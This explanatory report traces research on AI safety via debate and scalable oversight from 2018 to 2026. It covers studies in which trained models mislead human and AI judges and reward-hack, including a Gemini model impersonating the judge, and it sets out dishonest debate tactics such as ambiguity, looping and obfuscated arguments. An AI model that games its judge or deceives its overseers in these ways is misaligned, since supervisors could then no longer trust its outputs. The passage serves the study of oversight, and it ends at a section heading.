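# AI safety via debate at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, 2018 to 2026

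## The problem debate was meant to solve

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors can neither find nor check alone. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, and the verdict rewards the winner and penalises the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a judge who would miss a flaw in an argument could still recognise it once an opponent pointed it out.

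The proposal addresses a weakness in how developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not reliable. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a numerical score called the reward, and is adjusted slightly to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many such steps the model is very good at earning the reward, but how well it does the task depends on how the reward is determined.

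### Human judges and AI judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people rate a set of the language model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict those ratings, because people are too slow and expensive to score everything. Finally, the language model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This training directly optimizes only the predicted ratings. Those predictions can differ from what a person would think, and a person with limited time can misjudge whether an output is correct.

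Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with an AI model, which picks the better of two responses or scores a single response. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) replaces P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x. Developers can train a reward model on the AI's choices or use the AI's scores directly as rewards. This is much cheaper than paying raters, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reported that people preferred the outputs of the two methods at similar rates. But that comparison relied on human preferences, so it could not detect errors that people also miss.

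Some tasks need no judge. If a maths question has a known numerical answer, a short program can check the model's answer against it. Developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and they use RLHF and RLAIF for tasks that a program can't check this way.

### A proof that passed twelve reviews

The Manin constant conjecture is that a number attached to certain elliptic curves is always 1 or −1. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) give a proof in under thirty pages in *On The Manin Constant*. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, all among the strongest models then available, reviewed the work in twelve rounds and found no error. OSVerify, a system that Liu and others built specifically to check proofs, found one and suggested fixes.

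If those twelve reviews had been the reward in a training run, the flawed draft would have earned full marks, just as a correct proof would. A draft that openly marked the gap would probably have earned less. Over thousands of proofs, the model would get better at writing gaps that reviewers do not notice, even though no one intended it.

A model is reward hacking when it earns high reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. It can learn to do this when the judge errs in a consistent direction, whereas random errors slow its learning.

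Wen and colleagues measured the effect on people. They trained a small model to write programs, rewarding it when a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, as a stand-in for a hurried human check. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs the model wrote after training than of those it wrote before, while the share of correct programs barely rose. Their error rate went from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model wrote less readable code and made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Experts with more time would surely have done better, so the exact figures don't carry over to other settings. But the people who supply ratings for RLHF normally have limited time too.

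AI judges fail in the same way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school-level maths problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on its own verdicts. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, and a panel of three that had to be unanimous still accepted 55% of them.

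Zhou had deliberately suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which raised the limit on how far the judge's pass rate could exceed that accuracy. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge passes a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy is (1 − a)f − am, which is at most 1 − a. At an accuracy of 0.2 the gap could be as large as 0.8, and Zhou observed 0.735. When the model could reason in steps and got about 84% right, the limit was 0.164 and the gap 0.086. Reward hacking can inflate the pass rate most on the hardest tasks, where the model is usually wrong, and judges also tend to find those tasks hardest to check.

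The problem also occurs with more capable models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In their baseline run, which had no opponent, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, the model impersonated another participant, such as the judge, in about nine in ten solutions.

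### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions with slightly different emphases. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were concerned with making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, since supervisors are short of time. Bowman and colleagues focused in 2022 on the limits of supervisors' ability, because AI systems may outperform them at most of the relevant skills.

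The shortage of time is already severe. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, and by Liu's account about half of them were unverified at release. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, describes experts gathering at Harvard for two days to grade AI answers to ten research problems, a job that one organiser called "painful, thankless". Peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. Software companies have the same trouble with code. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI to review code had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. (That is only a correlation. The most overloaded reviewers may be the ones who reach for AI help.)

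Debate was meant mainly to help people supervise AI systems whose behavior they lack the ability to judge. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, gives two examples: an AI system working in computer security and one coordinating a large set of industrial robots. A person could watch either system for as long as they liked and still not know whether it was behaving well.

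### Why checking can be easier than finding

All of these methods rely on the fact that recognising good work often takes less skill than producing it. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the example of gymnastics, where someone who cannot do a flip can still see that another person did it gracefully.

Formal mathematics has the most extreme cases. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for over 150 years, as 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).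 Persuasive wording has no effect on such a program, but the program needs a precise formal statement of what the proof should establish, which experts had vetted beforehand. Nobody can write such a statement for "this code change is well designed" or "this medical advice is safe".

Without a formal checker, it is less certain that checking an answer is easier than finding one. When Zhou's judge was told to solve the problem again with the proposed answer in view, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. Committing first worked because the judge could solve nearly all of those problems itself, but scalable oversight is mainly needed for problems the judge can't solve.

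Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, split proof checking into searching for possible errors and deciding whether a particular proposed error is real and serious. They measured how well a model separated good cases from bad, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions to research-level problems and 0.90 when judging specific proposed errors. OSVerify, the system that caught the mistake in the Manin constant proof, divides the work in this way. It also found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints that the team gave it.

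This is close to the intuition behind debate, where the opponent searches for flaws and the judge only has to assess what the opponent found. An important difference is that nobody had trained the error-finding half of OSVerify to persuade its judge. A debater is rewarded for persuading the judge, so a convincing invented flaw earns it as much reward as a real one. Debate also depends on a debater being able to find the flaw, and OpenAI's researchers later encountered obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate.

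### Five complexity classes

The theory of debate borrows its vocabulary from computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory problems require. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, and theorists treat this as a rough stand-in for "feasible". Later sections use five classes of yes-or-no problems:

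- P: problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP: problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- MA: the same as NP, except that the checker may toss coins and has a small chance of error.
- PSPACE: problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP: problems where a "yes" may need an exponentially long proof, which takes exponential time to check.

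Irving and colleagues used three complexity classes, P, NP and PSPACE, to sort tasks by how much a judge can do, with a polynomial-time algorithm standing in for the human. Each class contains the one before it. P covers questions the judge can answer directly, and NP covers questions where the judge can check an answer that someone else supplies. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. They described these results as only analogies, because real judges are not algorithms that always apply the same rule and real debaters do not play perfectly.

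### From theory to production training

The history of debate is easier to follow when sorted into five stages, because many steps lie between a theorem about perfect players and a change in how a company trains its products.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence that a project reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory on paper | Researchers define a debate game and analyse it mathematically | A proof that honest debaters win, with stated assumptions about debaters and judge |
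| Experiments with human debaters | People play the debaters, usually knowing more than the judge | Measured accuracy of judges, on questions whose answers the experimenters know |
| Inference-time debate | Existing models debate on instruction, with no training for the game | The judge's accuracy with and without the debate |
| Research training runs | Verdicts change the debaters through reinforcement learning | Accuracy tracked over the run, against a baseline without an opponent |
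| Production training | Verdicts supply part of the reward for a model that the developer releases | A technical report, or a named employee's statement, about a specific model |

Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) belongs to the first stage. It limits the computing time of debaters and judge and analyses which strategies win, but a winning strategy can exist without any training run finding it. Good results from inference-time debate may not hold after training, because models that have never been rewarded for winning have had no occasion to learn the judge's weaknesses. The maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues clearly belongs to the fourth stage, since it trained the debaters and measured the outcome, but it did so on a research model.

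The standard for counting debate as part of production training has to be strict, because many cases come close without qualifying. A research agenda that lists debate as a goal does not qualify, and neither does using one model to criticise another's output after training has finished. Companies publish little about how they train their models, so the lack of a published account is weak evidence either way.

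Three organisations did most of the work described in this report. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, published the original proposal. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and conducts and funds research on their safety. It does not release commercial models, so its work can be used in training such models only if a company adopts it.

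## OpenAI's 2018 proposal

When the debate proposal came out in May 2018, language models could not hold a sensible debate, so most of the paper is argument rather than experiment. Irving and colleagues defined a game, gave reasons to think honesty would be the winning strategy, and ran one small experiment on images of handwritten digits.

### The rules

A debate runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
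2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.

The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains exactly what the other loses. The judge follows a simple instruction, such as choosing "the agent who said the most useful true thing" as the winner.

In the paper's main example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge now leans towards her. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure at any of these points, so the judge's confidence is a poor signal for when to stop. The debate ends when one side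 has no further argument that it expects to change the verdict. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

The model is trained by self-play, arguing both sides so that they are evenly matched, and reinforcement learning makes winning statements more likely. As in RLHF, a second model learns to predict people's verdicts and judges most of the debates. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer, since a model that has learned to expect a capable opponent should open with the answer it can best defend.

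Both debaters can give the true answer, and Irving and colleagues hoped that well-trained debaters would. They based this hope on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A dishonest debater has to keep a false story consistent with every fact that the opponent might raise and the judge might check, while an honest opponent only has to find one inconsistency. For this to work, the judge must treat one refuted point as decisive, even if the same debater made several other points that sounded good.

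The authors called this an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they expected honesty to be the best strategy for both sides at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They also hoped that ordinary training methods could get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting model would be about as capable as one trained without safety measures. Capability matters for adoption because companies have little reason to use a training method that makes their products worse.

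### One path through a very large tree

In the theoretical case for debate, a polynomial-time algorithm H stands in for the human judge and outputs yes or no. Given only a question q, H can solve the problems in P. When a single model also supplies a supporting statement x for H to check, the answer is yes if some x convinces H, written ∃x H(q, x). Problems of this form make up NP. Irving and colleagues compared the NP case to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model may find a solution that no person could, but a person still has to recognise it as good.

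Adding an opponent changes which problems H can decide. Alice chooses x to get a yes, and Bob then chooses y to get a no. Alice can be sure of winning only if some x gets a yes whatever y Bob chooses, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can decide every problem in PSPACE. The proof is short because a textbook theorem states that every PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating formula of this kind.

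With two options per turn and 100 turns, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible debates, and the judge reads only one of them. That debate is informative because strong players chose the moves. Bob would use his strongest objection, so if Alice wins against his best play, no objection would have worked. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is stronger from a single game between them, even if the amateur can't assess the individual moves.

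For example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must then say how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15, and her two numbers have to add up to seven. The true counts are four and two, so at least one of her numbers is false. Say she answers four and three. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to split her three between 8–11 and 12–15, which contain one prime each, so she must give another false count. Bob keeps choosing a range with a false count until the claim concerns a single integer, such as that 15 is prime. The judge checks it, and Alice loses. This takes four splits for 16 numbers and 100 for 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. If Alice had answered six, she could have given true counts at every split, and Bob would have had no false one to choose.

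The judge's work here is adding and testing one number, but the debaters' work is enormous, because Alice needs the true count and Bob needs to know which half is wrong. For numbers of n bits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. The theorem limits only the judge's computing power and assumes that the debaters' is unbounded. Irving and colleagues took the result to mean that, in principle, the strength of the models, rather than that of the supervisor, could limit what debate achieves. Theorists at DeepMind later worked on the assumption of unbounded debaters, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomially many steps.

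*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge can do even less work than the 2018 paper showed. It also assumes all-powerful debaters, and it measures the judge's work by the number of bits the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the output and two inputs of that step. For a computation with s steps, this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

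Both of these protocols check that someone carried out a computation correctly. Christiano's earlier proposal, *Advisor games*, explains why this might not be enough. In it, a friendly and an adversarial advisor each recommend a decision to a judge who doesn't know which is which. The friendly advisor can win easily by running a fixed algorithm. When the two disagree about its output, they keep subdividing the computation until the judge can check a single step. The judge then knows who ran the algorithm faithfully, but still has to trust that the algorithm gives good advice. Counting primes avoids this problem because everyone agrees on what a prime is, but there is no agreed procedure for choosing a holiday, let alone for deciding whether a plan is safe.

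### Amplification and AlphaGo

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving said he arrived at debate after thinking about amplification, Christiano's method for training a model on questions that are too hard for people. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, the model answers those, and the person combines its answers to answer the original question. The model then trains on the result and can help with harder questions. Irving worried that splitting questions this way would be inefficient, and that safe systems built with amplification would lose out to unsafe ones.

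Irving was also considering a chain in which one model answers, a second explains the answer, a third explains the explanation, and so on, but he thought this was ridiculously complicated. Then DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, became very strong, partly by searching through possible moves during training. Irving saw that if the second model looked for flaws in the answer and the third looked for flaws in those flaws, the chain became a two-player zero-sum game, a kind of game that machine learning had just proved very good at.

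Debate and amplification explore similar trees. An amplified answer is reliable if every sub-answer beneath it is correct. In a debate, the opponent picks the sub-answer most likely to be false, and the argument continues only on that one. The complexity class PSPACE can be defined in two corresponding ways, as the problems that polynomial-length games can settle or as the problems that polynomial-depth recursion can solve.

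Debate differs from amplification mainly in that the debaters think of the sub-questions, rather than the people judging the answer. Irving's example was a group of well-meaning people assessing a job applicant whose name sounds black. If it never occurs to them to ask whether the name is affecting their judgement, amplification will carry their bias into the answer. In a debate, a debater can raise the question. Debates can also be shorter. If a judge can compare any two holiday destinations, two moves are enough to find the best one, because the second debater will name a better place if there is one. Amplification has to narrow down the options through rounds of comparison.

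This advantage disappears if the opponent is weak. Suppose Alice claims there are no black swans when exactly one exists. A perfect opponent would point to it, but a real one may never find it, so Alice's false claim could win. Irving gave this example and said that the argument for short debates "leans a whole lot on debaters being very strong".

### Tests with images

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters who were more capable than the judge, but few systems in 2018 were better than people at anything relevant, so they gave the debaters more information instead. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed.

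The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels. One debater was honest and the other dishonest. In the main version, the dishonest debater first had to declare which wrong digit it would argue for. The two then took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. For each image, the dishonest debater could try all nine wrong digits and won if any succeeded. In a version that was harder for the honest debater, the dishonest debater did not declare a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

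| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate without a declared lie | Debate with a declared lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The usually quoted numbers in the last column somewhat overstate how much debate helped, because the judge chose between two digits when the lie was declared but among ten when the pixels were random. The judge also chose among ten in the version without a declared lie, so the rises from 59.4% to 74.4% and from 48.2% to 59.7% are a fairer comparison. Debate still helped there, even though half the pixels came from a player trying to mislead the judge. The version with a declared lie is closer to the intended game, in which debaters commit to their answers at the start.

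A classifier looking at true pixels is very different from a person listening to arguments. The dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, whereas a debater using words can make things up. The judge lacked information, but unlike a person, it could not be flattered or misunderstand a sentence. The debaters weren't trained. They chose their moves with a search algorithm that tried 10,000 continuations per move and could consult the judge directly. The result therefore shows that good honest moves existed in this game, but not that a model would learn to find them through training. OpenAI's blog post on the work offered the intuition that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. The experiment did not test whether the same is true of arguments about subjects such as medicine or policy.

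In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) turned the pixel game into a mathematical model. Debaters reveal true features of the world one at a time, and the judge updates perfectly on each. An honest debater can guarantee the right answer only if it has enough turns to reveal every feature that matters. Kovařík and Carey left out false claims, reasoning that a debater would not lie if its opponent could expose the lie and the judge could check and punish it. This assumption is reasonable for the pixel game, but it leaves out much of what makes human debates hard to judge.

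OpenAI also built a website where people could play all three roles. Two debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees a blank screen. The debaters can say anything, true or false, and can draw rectangles to show where things are. Each can reveal one real pixel during the game, but the judge can also learn about pixels that stay hidden. If one debater, Alice, says a pixel is green and the other, Bob, knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so leaving it hidden effectively concedes the point.

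In one example Alice honestly says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, arguing for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, and Bob needs another lie to explain why it doesn't. In informal games at OpenAI the honest player usually won. This is weak evidence, because people find it hard to make up consistent details quickly and an AI debater might not. A judge could even ruin the game by asking each player to name as many details of the photo as possible in 15 seconds, which is easy for the honest player and very hard for the other. Single pixels also settle only some disagreements, because two players can agree on the colour of a dark patch and still argue over whether it is a nose or a shadow.

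### The authors' own worries

Irving and colleagues gave more space to what might go wrong than to their experiment. They were most concerned about the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be impossible to beat. They suggested taking majority votes, selecting and training better judges, and not using debate for questions that people judge badly. A debater should also be able to win by showing that a question can't be settled, although debate would be useless if that always worked.

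Another worry was that judges might not understand the debate. "AI safety via debate" gives the example of a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to one inference, which the judge may be able to check by its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. Alice can't keep rejecting earlier steps, because by naming the *first* mistake she accepted everything before it. The researchers expected readers to find this unsettling, and they did not claim to know whether real people could judge this way. They were even less sure about arguments that weigh many pieces of evidence together, because a debate follows only one piece to the end.

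The halving method can check a simulation whose steps are fully determined, but if the steps involve randomness, Alice can choose a series of individually plausible events that are extremely unlikely to occur together. The paper left this problem open. Simple statistics are also awkward to debate. For example, a debate about the average height of all people has to split the population repeatedly until it reaches one person. In the interview, Irving suggested instead picking a person at random and penalising the debater by the squared difference between that person's height and its claim, which makes the true average the best claim. He had no equally neat solution for vaguer judgements, such as a forecaster's feeling that it will rain tomorrow.

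Training might also fail to reach honest play. "AI safety via debate" described a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against older versions of the model sometimes prevents such cycles. The paper acknowledged that rewarding an AI system for being convincing sounds dangerous, but argued that rewarding both debaters for seeming honest would be worse, because they could agree on the same lie and neither would have a reason to expose it.

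Finally, debate takes more computation than training a model to answer directly, and some of the model's capacity may go into arguing. Irving and colleagues replied that looking for objections to one's own ideas is a good way to think, so the training might improve answers anyway. They added that a trustworthy system would still be worth having if it arrived somewhat later, "as long as the delay is acceptable". They had no answer to competitive pressure, which largely determines whether a company accepts a delay.

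### People in place of models

Several of these worries concern people, and machine learning experiments in 2019 could not address them. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and his OpenAI colleague Amanda Askell proposed that people play both the debaters and the judge until language models were good enough. They argued that lessons about human judges would remain useful even if the algorithms changed.

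Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. A judge willing to drop a bias once someone points it out would reach better verdicts than they could alone, but one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would teach the debaters to confirm it. They guessed that debate helps when the judge's ability is above some threshold and does harm when it is below, but nobody knew which side most people fall on. In a 2018 talk in London, Askell compared finding good judges to Philip Tetlock's research on "superforecasters", people who predict world events unusually well year after year.

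A useful experiment has to meet competing conditions. The experimenters must know the right answer without the judge knowing it, and the wrong answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge. The full argument must be too long to fit into the debate, since otherwise the honest side could write it out. The judge must be able to check some facts, but must not see nervous pauses or other signs that would give away a human liar but not an AI system.

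OpenAI staff tried a few debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with non-experts as judges. In an early one, the judge who was present sided with the dishonest debater after misunderstanding the question. The judge had hardly spoken, so the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they said could be false. The judge and several people who later read the transcript all identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell presented this later debate as an illustration, not as data.

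They had a much larger programme in mind, and thought that aligning a very capable system might take up to tens of millions of brief answers and verdicts from up to tens of thousands of people. In its announcement of the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI said that it was hiring full-time social scientists to start the work and had helped to organise a workshop at Stanford.

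The hardest requirement was to find people who are good at arguing for something false. Few experts have practised building a consistent lie about their own subject. If such an expert loses to the honest side, the result may be little evidence of how a judge would fare against a model trained on millions of debates. Irving and Askell therefore wanted the human debaters to practise against each other, with the weaker ones dropping out, before anyone measured the judges. They warned that even then, a better dishonest strategy might exist that no one had found. OpenAI's later experiments with human debaters found one such strategy, known as obfuscated arguments.

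## OpenAI's human debaters and the obfuscated arguments problem

In the second half of 2019, an OpenAI team called Reflection-Humans began running debates with people in all three roles, as Irving and Askell had proposed. The main researchers were Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. In early 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the rules they had reached so far in *Writeup*, and were fairly hopeful about them. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* a problem they did not know how to fix.

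The human debaters stood in for AI systems. If the team found rules under which honest experts reliably won in front of lay judges, developers could try those rules in training. If people kept finding dishonest ways to win, a very capable model would probably find them too.

### Physics puzzles and lay judges

The early debates had almost no rules. Two debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, read the transcripts and chose an answer. The team planned to compare their accuracy with that of people who had read nothing and of people who had read one explanation, which might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges, who spent about an hour on each debate and could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, so inattentive judges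 were only part of the problem.

After this, the team replaced the statistical comparisons with a much stricter standard. Judges had to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate, and participants had to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. This was quicker to measure than a small difference from a baseline, so the team could change the rules more often. Whenever a debate went wrong, the researchers described the failure as precisely as they could, designed a rule to prevent it and tried again. If a set of rules seemed to work, they planned to test it with harder questions, more debates and eventually bounties for dishonest wins. They did most of this work among themselves because the rules still had many failures that were easy to find.

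Neither write-up gives the number of debates, the number of judges or the share of correct verdicts, so readers cannot tell how close any version of the rules came to 90%. The evidence consists of worked examples and participants' impressions, which are enough to show that a dishonest tactic exists but not how often it wins.

Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same. Floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills exactly the space the ice occupied below the surface. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but preferred physics because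 it made the debaters use concepts that the judge found confusing.

The OpenAI team rejected puzzles with a single decisive argument and puzzles whose answers the debaters knew only from observation. They rejected a question about slinkies for the second reason. Videos showed clearly what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why. Leaving out such questions made sense in a first test, but a lot of expert knowledge is of this kind, and Barnes and Christiano later saw this as a main limit on what debate could do.

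### Repairs to the rules

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could avoid the weak parts of their own argument. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "density varying" meant, and added a new question. Judges lost track of which points each side had answered. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes explained that closer reading would not solve this. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a lay judge cannot tell which accusation to look into.

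The repair was a form of recursive debate. In each round, both debaters write two to four claims supporting their position, in at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. The next round is about one of the challenged objections, and the rounds continue until the dispute is very narrow. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. As a precaution, the 2019 rules let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

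Both debaters write at the same time because explaining the problem first had been an advantage. A dishonest debater who went first could divide the problem up unhelpfully and then say only true things within that framework, which left the honest debater attacking that account rather than giving a better one.

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that exactly one debater was completely honest. One clear lie should then decide the debate, and judges can accept anything both debaters agree on. In real training both debaters may lie, but the researchers argued that honesty is still the best strategy if it beats every dishonest strategy when one side is honest. They were less sure that training would find this strategy. Reinforcement learning improves models in small steps, and a judge who rewards only perfect honesty doesn't reward a model for becoming slightly less dishonest.

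**Misleading implications.** A debater can make several claims that are all true but together suggest something false. The recursive rules made this worse, because the honest debater had to choose one claim to attack and none of them was wrong. Barnes and Christiano added a "meta-debate" question to every round, asking which answer looks better given everything both sides have said. The honest debater can choose to debate this question and explain why the true claims don't support the conclusion. They also asked judges to decide which of two answers was better, rather than whether claims were true, since some claims have no clear truth value, such as "the king of France is bald" when France has no king.

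**Ambiguity** was much harder to deal with, and recursive debate had made it worse by cutting claims off from their context. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and supports this by saying that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the second claim is false. The debater can wait to see which part the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that makes that part correct.

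In this case the opponent could simply ask. Some versions of the problem in the iceberg debates were harder to resolve. One dishonest argument was that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases", so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't cause a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. This was hard to explain to a lay judge in 250 characters, and the phrase had several other reasonable meanings. A rule against ambiguity wouldn't help, because honest debaters also have to use short, vague phrases.

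The solution was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a claim. The copy has no access to anything that happened afterwards. It can't predict which meaning of "the iceberg" will be convenient later, so it has to pick one or answer at random. The honest debater asks it several times. If the answers agree, the honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument they make false, and if they vary, it shows the judge the contradiction. Barnes told Filan that she had wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. Christiano mentioned this to their colleague Chelsea Voss, who knew of a similar device in complexity theory and suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater instead.

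Human debaters can't be copied and saved, so the human experiments needed substitutes. In one, a debater who got an unexpected answer could send the debate back to the point where the unclear phrase first appeared, and the opponent had to commit to a meaning. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. In another, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered the questions, which gave debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they meant.

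AI systems are easy to copy, but the researchers expected cross-examination to cause problems in training. It rewards a dishonest debater for being unpredictable to its opponent and consistent with its own copies, but the opponent is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates cannot coordinate privately and lose if they choose different moves. They thought this game had no equilibrium, so training on it might never stabilize.

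**Looping.** Under later rules, the debater who chose the next branch could be picked at random. A dishonest debater could use their turns to return to the same irrelevant question, so the debate never reached anything the judge could check. Being able to force a draw every time would make dishonesty almost as damaging to debate as being able to win. Barnes and Christiano therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the branch. If neither debater accepts the deduction, the debate ends. If one does, that debater chooses, and if both do, one of them is picked at random. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can accept the deduction for several rounds and recover all the lost points at the end. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a flaw.

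When the honest answer was a probability, a dishonest debater could win through false precision. Suppose the honest debater says that something is 98% likely and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The fix was a scoring rule based on the logarithms of the two probabilities. With natural logarithms, the overconfident debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the event happens and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it doesn't. Its average score is 0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3, a loss of about 0.09 per claim. The debaters also had to aim for the highest expected score rather than the most wins.

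An honest debater might know that two of the opponent's claims can't both be true but not know which is false. Giving each claim a 50% probability would leave open that both are true. The rules therefore made each probability conditional on the opponent's earlier claims being true. The honest debater could then give claim A a 50% chance of being true, and claim B a 0% chance if A is true.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

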